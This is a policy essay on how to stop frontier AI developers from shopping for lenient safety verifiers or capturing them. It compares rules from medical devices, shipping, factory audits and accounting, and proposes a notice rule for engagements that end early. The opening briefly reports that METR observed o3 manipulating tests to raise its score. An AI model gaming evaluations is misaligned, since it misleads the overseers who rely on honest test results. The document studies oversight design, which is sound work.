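The best-known case of rushed testing is METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said it had less time with them than with an earlier model, and that more work would probably have drawn better performance out of them. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests to improve its score. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

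The public learned of this because METR was able to publish it. It learned of Anthropic's redactions for the same reason, and it should also learn of any access that OpenAI refuses Transluce, which has promised to list its requests and OpenAI's answers. These disclosure rights improve on an ordinary confidential audit, but they work best when an evaluator stays long enough to write a report.

None of these cases is verifier shopping. The developers restricted an evaluator's work, but there is no sign that they took the same question to a more lenient evaluator. They currently have little reason to, because they don't need a favourable report from METR to release a model, and the only harm from an unfavourable one is some damage to their reputation. Developers would be more tempted if a licence or a legal defence depended on the verdict, so the lack of verifier shopping so far is a poor guide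 to how they would behave under the proposed laws.

A case of verifier shopping would also be hard to spot. Suppose a developer gives METR an unreleased model in March, hears that the early results are bad, and hires another evaluator in April. Under the policy in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved would know which developer it was, and they would use a codename even among themselves. That secrecy protects developers' plans and makes them more willing to share models early. When the model came out, readers would see the second evaluator's results and perhaps notice that METR's were missing, but METR might have been too busy to evaluate the model.

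## Rules that would limit shopping and capture among AI verifiers

An AI regulator could prevent most verifier shopping by picking each developer's verifier itself. To do that well, it would need more qualified verifiers than exist today and expert staff to check their work. It could start much sooner by requiring developers and verifiers to report every engagement that ends early. California's laws and the July version of the FRONTIER Act contain no such requirement.

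Earlier industries settled these questions in different ways.

| | Who picks the verifier? | Who pays? | Who learns of a bad result? | How do authorities check the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (EU) | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Everyone learns of refusals; only authorities and notified bodies learn of withdrawals | They review files and inspect notified bodies jointly |
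| Ships | The owner | The owner | The next society gets a list of unfinished repairs | Port inspectors board ships and publish results by society |
| Factories (Gujarat) | Software, at random | The factory, at a fixed price | The state pollution board | Officials review reports, but were not doing back-checks in 2019 |
| Company accounts (US) | The company | The company | The public, within four business days of a change of auditor | Inspectors read a sample of audit files |

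The most complete system, tested in the Gujarat experiment, combined random assignment of auditors, payment from a central fund, and back-checks. It cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

### How AI differs

Frontier developers and verifiers are both scarce. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, counts roughly five frontier developers. Khan thinks a pool of qualified auditors doesn't yet exist in any meaningful sense. Californian business groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's analysis of SB 813.

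Such small numbers make it hard to compare verifiers statistically. European port authorities don't rate a classification society until it has had 60 inspections in three years. An AI verifier that wrote two reports a year for each of two clients would need 15 years to reach 60 reports. But with five developers there would be only ten reports a year, so a regulator could read every one closely.

According to Khan, there is also no agreed way to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and a developer could choose the one whose method favors it, even if neither is lenient.

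Hadfield and Clark suggest starting with a broad principle, such as requiring high confidence that attackers can't use a model to help make biological weapons. A group of experts would judge whether each verifier's methods met that standard and add specific requirements as they learned more. This is a sensible start, but in the early years a regulator would struggle to prove that a lenient verdict was wrong.

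Outsiders can't see much of the evidence. Rival manufacturers were able to complain about a poorly assessed catheter, but a rival AI developer can't examine the safeguards on an unreleased model. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier might also go years without an accident that exposes it.

Customers may not demand strict checks either. In the AI Frontiers essay, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains that the product-testing company UL can do honest work for the manufacturers who pay it because their customers want a reliable safety mark. The people who buy an electrical appliance are usually the ones it might hurt, but an AI system could attack a company that never bought it.

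### Free choice, with a licence at stake

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, developers could choose and switch verifiers freely, but the government would revoke the licence of any verifier that failed to achieve the required outcomes. Every licensed verifier would have to meet the same safety standard, so developers would compare them on cost and efficiency. Verifiers would have a commercial reason to invent better tests and to report rivals that won business by cheating. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act on similar grounds, and welcomes the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice.

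The best argument for letting developers choose their verifiers is that the science is young and nobody knows which methods will work. But Hadfield and Clark admit that two or three customers could not sustain a competitive market of verifiers. They hope verifiers licensed in several countries could reach a larger market. That would help with facial recognition, which many companies sell, but probably not with frontier models, because the same few developers supply most countries.

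The threat to revoke a licence is also weak when verifiers are scarce. Suppose three verifiers can each take two clients, and five developers must each hire a verifier. If one verifier loses its licence, the other two can serve only four of the five developers. The regulator must then exempt the fifth developer from the rules, stop that developer's work, or let the bad verifier continue. Verifiers can foresee this, so they have little reason to fear revocation.

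In general, with n verifiers that can each take c clients, and d developers, the regulator can revoke any one licence without stranding a developer only if

(n − 1) × c ≥ d

A fourth verifier would be enough in this example, because six places would remain. A government team that could take over one developer at short notice would also be enough. (Staff from the banned verifier might join the other two and restore some capacity, but perhaps not for months.)

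### A common fund

Under pooled funding, developers pay into a common fund, which pays the verifiers. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommends either pooled or government funding, so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator.

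Paying verifiers from a shared fund achieves little if their income still depends on which developers choose them. Suppose five developers each pay $6 million a year into the fund, which pays a verifier $6 million for each developer that picks it. A verifier that loses a client by being strict still loses $6 million a year. To remove that pressure, either the fund would have to pay for each verifier's team over several years, regardless of which developers it checked, or the regulator would have to assign the clients.

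ARI would also cap the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. Under a 25% cap, a verifier that earns half its income from each of two developers would have to double its income through other work. That work might be consulting, which could create new conflicts of interest. ARI would adjust the cap to the size of the market, which probably means a loose cap at first.

Government funding has a different weakness, because politicians can cut it. Hadfield and Clark point out that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. A levy on developers would be a more secure source of money than an annual budget vote. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would charge large developers small fees to cover the cost of registering them. Congress could extend these fees to cover verification.

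### Assignment by the regulator

Anthropic warns in its framework that developers may go "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be randomly assigned to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. The company may not lobby for this, however. Hashim (2026) judged in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic later circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

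Having the regulator assign verifiers deals with shopping directly, and the Gujarat results support it. A random draw from a published list would be safer than letting an official choose, because an official could send a hostile verifier to a company that the government disliked. But a draw needs enough eligible verifiers. If one of three has no capacity and another has just hired the developer's head of security, the regulator has only one left to assign.

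Developers would have to show their secrets to an organisation they didn't choose, and some of their objections would be reasonable. A regulator could let them object on specific grounds, such as poor security or a conflict of interest, and record each objection. If developers had an unlimited right to object, they could reject verifiers until they got one they liked.

ARI proposes a compromise in three phases:

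1. The government examines every developer itself.
2. Each developer also hires one accredited verifier of its choice for each type of risk.
3. Where there are enough good verifiers, the developer chooses one and the government assigns another. Government examiners still do a share of the work.

If two examinations produced markedly different findings, the regulator would review them. In the first section's invented example, the most lenient verifier passed 60% of unsafe products, while the others passed 10%. If a developer picked the lenient verifier and the regulator assigned one of the others, only 6% of unsafe products would pass both, assuming the verifiers' mistakes were independent. Of 1,000 products, 300 would get split verdicts, and 174 of those would be unsafe. A disagreement would therefore be a good reason to investigate, but far from proof that the chosen verifier was lenient.

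Using two verifiers per developer doubles the demand for scarce experts. Five developers would need ten places. If each verifier had room for two clients, then by the formula above the regulator would need at least six verifiers to be able to revoke one licence and still have enough places.

### Mandatory insurance

Weil would replace licensed verifiers with insurers. Developers would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess their safety or hire a specialist to do it. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money when claims arrived. The government would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, but it would not have to decide which models are safe.

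Two safety bodies backed by insurers are encouraging precedents. Fire insurers backed UL when it began in 1894 because they paid when buildings burned and so needed honest advice about electricity. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars prevent crashes with pedestrians. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, although many other things also made driving safer.

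The main objection is that an insurer can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and its insurer's liability stops at $10 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $10 million. The premium would reflect about 1% of the danger. (The figures are invented, but Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.)

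Weil accepts this point and would keep public oversight of extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must for nuclear accidents. That could discourage shopping, because developers would have a reason to complain if a rival hired a lenient verifier.

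Insurers may also find the ordinary risks hard to price. Trout and colleagues say good models of frontier AI risk are still missing. They have ties to a company that is building such models, and one of them sits on METR's board, a connection METR would need to disclose if insurers began paying for its assessments. The scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose view LawAI discusses, doubt that insurers will price AI risk in ways that reduce it. An insurer can also limit its losses without making anyone safer, by excluding dangerous events from the policy.

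### Government testing

Khan argues that the government could test the models itself, since there are only about five developers. Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, as in the federal programme that vets cloud computing services. Government testing might be quicker to set up than a new private industry, and companies would not be paying their own assessors. The government also has classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that private verifiers lack.

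Hiring would be the hardest part, because most people who can test frontier models work for the developers, which pay far more than the government. Khan notes that an earlier House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. Khan expects the shortage of experts to limit CAISI more than computing costs will.

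An overloaded agency may also let models through unchecked. OpenAI has proposed a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, but would let developers release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead. Otherwise the check would be weakest when the agency was busiest, and developers might learn to submit their models at the same time.

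ARI expects the work eventually to exceed what the government can do, as developers release more models and use more of them internally. Its phased plan is a good answer to the current shortage because the government would start the checks, and private verifiers would take on work only after showing they could do it. Insurance could cover more ordinary harms alongside the plan. The plan's main weakness is that it depends at the start on a government team that Congress has not yet funded.

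### How often to rotate verifiers

ARI would require private verifiers and government examination teams to rotate periodically, but doesn't say how often. Evidence from other industries is stronger for rotating the person who leads the work than for rotating the organisation.

A three-year limit for lead assessors would be a reasonable starting point, with at least two years before they could return. The outgoing lead could brief the new one but should not sign or supervise later reports. In a small organisation, the two may still work closely together, so rotation would only partly break old habits.

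Rotating whole organisations would be difficult with only three of them. In the example with six places for five developers, only one place is free at any time. A developer that had to move would have to go to the verifier with the free place, even if that verifier knew little about the developer's main risks. But the developer would have no choice of verifier, so it couldn't use the move to shop.

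Changing verifiers may be less disruptive in AI than in accounting, because knowledge of a developer's models goes out of date quickly. But a new verifier would have to learn how the developer makes decisions and where it keeps its records. Until more verifiers exist, a regulator could rotate the lead assessors and bring in a different organisation for occasional second opinions.

### A notice rule for engagements that end

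The following draft combines rules from medical devices, shipping and company audits. It is an inference from how those rules have worked.

| Point | Draft rule | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Either side ends, suspends, sharply narrows or doesn't renew an engagement | Withdrawn device applications |
| Who files | The developer and the verifier each file with the regulator | EU company audits |
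| Deadline | Four business days, or one if the verifier has seen signs of an imminent catastrophe | US company audits |
| Reasons | Each side says who ended the work and why, and describes any serious dispute over access, methods, findings or fees in the past two years | US and EU company audits |
| Unresolved findings | The verifier lists unfinished tests, provisional results and requests for access that the developer refused | Lists of unfinished ship repairs |
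| Former verifier's statement | Within ten business days, the verifier says whether it agrees with the developer's filing; no contract may prevent this | The former auditor's letter in the US |
| Handover | The verifier gives its files to the regulator and the new verifier within 14 days | Transfer of class |
| What is public | The names, the dates, who ended the work, whether a report was unfinished, and whether the two sides' accounts differ | US notices of auditor changes |

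The new verifier would have to explain in its first report what it did about each unresolved finding. Until it did, its verdict could count only provisionally, like a ship's interim certificate.

In the earlier example, a developer dismissed its verifier on 1 June with testing unfinished. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the government might not have learned of this until December. Under the draft rule, the government would know about the dismissal and the unfinished tests within days, and could order its own tests before the developer released the model.

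A developer might still sound out several verifiers before hiring one. A rule could therefore require it, when it signs a contract, to give the regulator a confidential list of every verifier it approached in the past year. The list should include requests for quotations, since those helped the reporters who invented a hip implant find out which notified bodies were lenient. The list would be short because there are so few verifiers.

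A voluntary scheme such as California's needs a different incentive, because developers could avoid a strict notice rule by not hiring a verifier. The state could let developers use an audit as evidence in court only if they disclosed every other audit of the same system, including unfinished ones. This would keep them from showing the court only the favorable audits.

### Objections to the notice rule

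Developers would worry about trade secrets, but the public notice would contain none, and it could name the company without naming an unreleased model. The detailed filings would go only to the regulator, which would see the unredacted material anyway under the FRONTIER Act.

Handing files over to a new verifier is a more serious concern, because each extra copy could be stolen. The developer could instead keep the files on its own secure system, as long as it couldn't change or delete them and the regulator and new verifier could read them. The old verifier also has secrets to protect from the new one, which is a competitor, such as test questions that took months to write. It could give the new verifier its results and transcripts, and give the test itself only to the regulator.

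Another objection is that ending an engagement would carry a stigma. With about five frontier developers, any ended engagement would make the news, and readers might mistake a dispute over fees for a safety problem. A verifier could exploit this by threatening to quit and criticize the developer publicly unless it got a better contract. The short public notice limits the damage, and penalties for knowingly false statements would discourage such threats. Some stigma would remain, but it would also make developers more reluctant to dismiss a verifier just as the results turned bad.

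The rule might also make early conversations less candid. Engineers may not mention a problem they are still fixing if they fear it will end up in a government file, and testers may keep their first suspicions to themselves. The rule should therefore cover only problems serious enough that the verifier would have reported them if the work had ended that day. A fault that the developer had already fixed to the verifier's satisfaction would not have to be reported. The American rule on reporting disagreements with auditors has a similar limit.

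Even then, it is hard to know how much less candid developers would be with verifiers. A regulator could try the rule for two years, ask verifiers in confidence whether developers had become more guarded, and narrow the filings if they had.

### Checking the verifiers' work

ARI wants the government to permanently conduct a share of examinations itself, so that its staff stay skilled and have their own results to compare with the verifiers'. Some of these examinations should be back-checks, chosen partly at random and partly because of warning signs such as the end of a verifier's engagement. The developer would need to keep the exact model and safeguards that the verifier tested, because a later version might behave differently.

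The first section's inequality gives a rough idea of how many back-checks a regulator needs. If losing its licence is the only penalty, a verifier with two equal clients needs a 25% chance of detection before leniency stops paying. Suppose a back-check exposes 60% of lenient reports. If the regulator repeated four of the ten reports each year, the chance of detection would be only 24%, so it would have to repeat five. Adding a fine worth as much as one client lowers the threshold to about 17%, and three back-checks would then be enough. (These figures are as invented as the originals, and they assume that the regulator really would revoke the licence.)

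A small verifier might not be able to pay a fine. A common fund could help by holding back part of each fee for two or three years and paying it to the verifier only if nobody had found a serious failure by then. If someone had, the verifier would lose money it hadn't yet had a chance to spend.

A regulator could also give each verifier a model with a hidden dangerous behaviour and check whether the verifier finds that behaviour. This would provide evidence about skill without waiting for a real disaster. It would provide less evidence about leniency, because a verifier that suspected a test would be stricter than usual.

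King suggests that CAISI could supply shared methods for evaluating models. A common set of core tests would make verifiers easier to compare, but part of every assessment should still be the verifier's own work, so that verifiers don't all miss the same dangers.

Until there are enough results to rank verifiers fairly, the regulator could publish a simple record for each one. The record could show how many of the verifier's reports officials had checked, how many serious problems officials found that the verifier had missed, and how many of its engagements had ended early. Anthropic's idea of rating verifiers on their public reasoning would help somewhat, but a polished report can still be based on poor tests.

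### Penalties short of revocation

The regulator needs penalties that don't leave developers without a verifier. It could make a verifier repeat bad work at its own expense, stop it from taking new clients, or bar the person who led the work. ARI would accredit verifiers separately for each type of risk, so a regulator could stop a verifier from assessing biological risks but let it keep assessing cybersecurity. Fines are another option, as they are for classification societies in the EU.

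Lawsuits could add to the pressure. ARI would give verifiers some protection from liability while the government was examining the same risks, and reduce it as the public came to depend on the verifiers' own work. This is more sensible than the near-total immunity in the July FRONTIER Act, because it would give new verifiers some help to start up while still making established ones pay for their negligence.

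### Staff who change sides

Many good assessors will have worked for a frontier developer and may want to work for one again. Khan considers this almost unavoidable and recommends cooling-off periods and rules that bar people from decisions in which they have a personal interest. ARI would restrict moves between developers and examiners, whether private or government.

A workable rule might bar lead assessors from joining a developer for a year after examining it. Assessors who discussed a job with a developer would also have to report it at once and stop work on that developer. Verifiers or the common fund could pay them for part of the year, since an unpaid ban would discourage people with rare skills from becoming assessors.

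Shares in a developer can influence an assessor more than a salary does. An assessor who used to work for a developer and still has $2 million of its shares would lose $100,000 if a bad report cut the share price by 5%. Assessors should sell such shares before they examine the company. If they can't because the company is private and restricts sales, they should examine a different developer.

The regulator's own staff need the same limits, extended to cover jobs with verifiers. An official who hopes to run a verifier next year has a reason to be lenient with it now, even if they have no connection to any developer. Such moves are likely when only a few organisations employ people with these skills.

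Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that no arrangement of private verifiers can make up for a government that is unwilling to regulate. But a law can make it easier to notice when the regulator stops doing its job, by requiring it to publish each year how many back-checks it planned, how many it carried out, and what it did about the failures it found. Gujarat's officials adopted random assignment but postponed the back-checks, and an annual count of zero would have made that hard to overlook.
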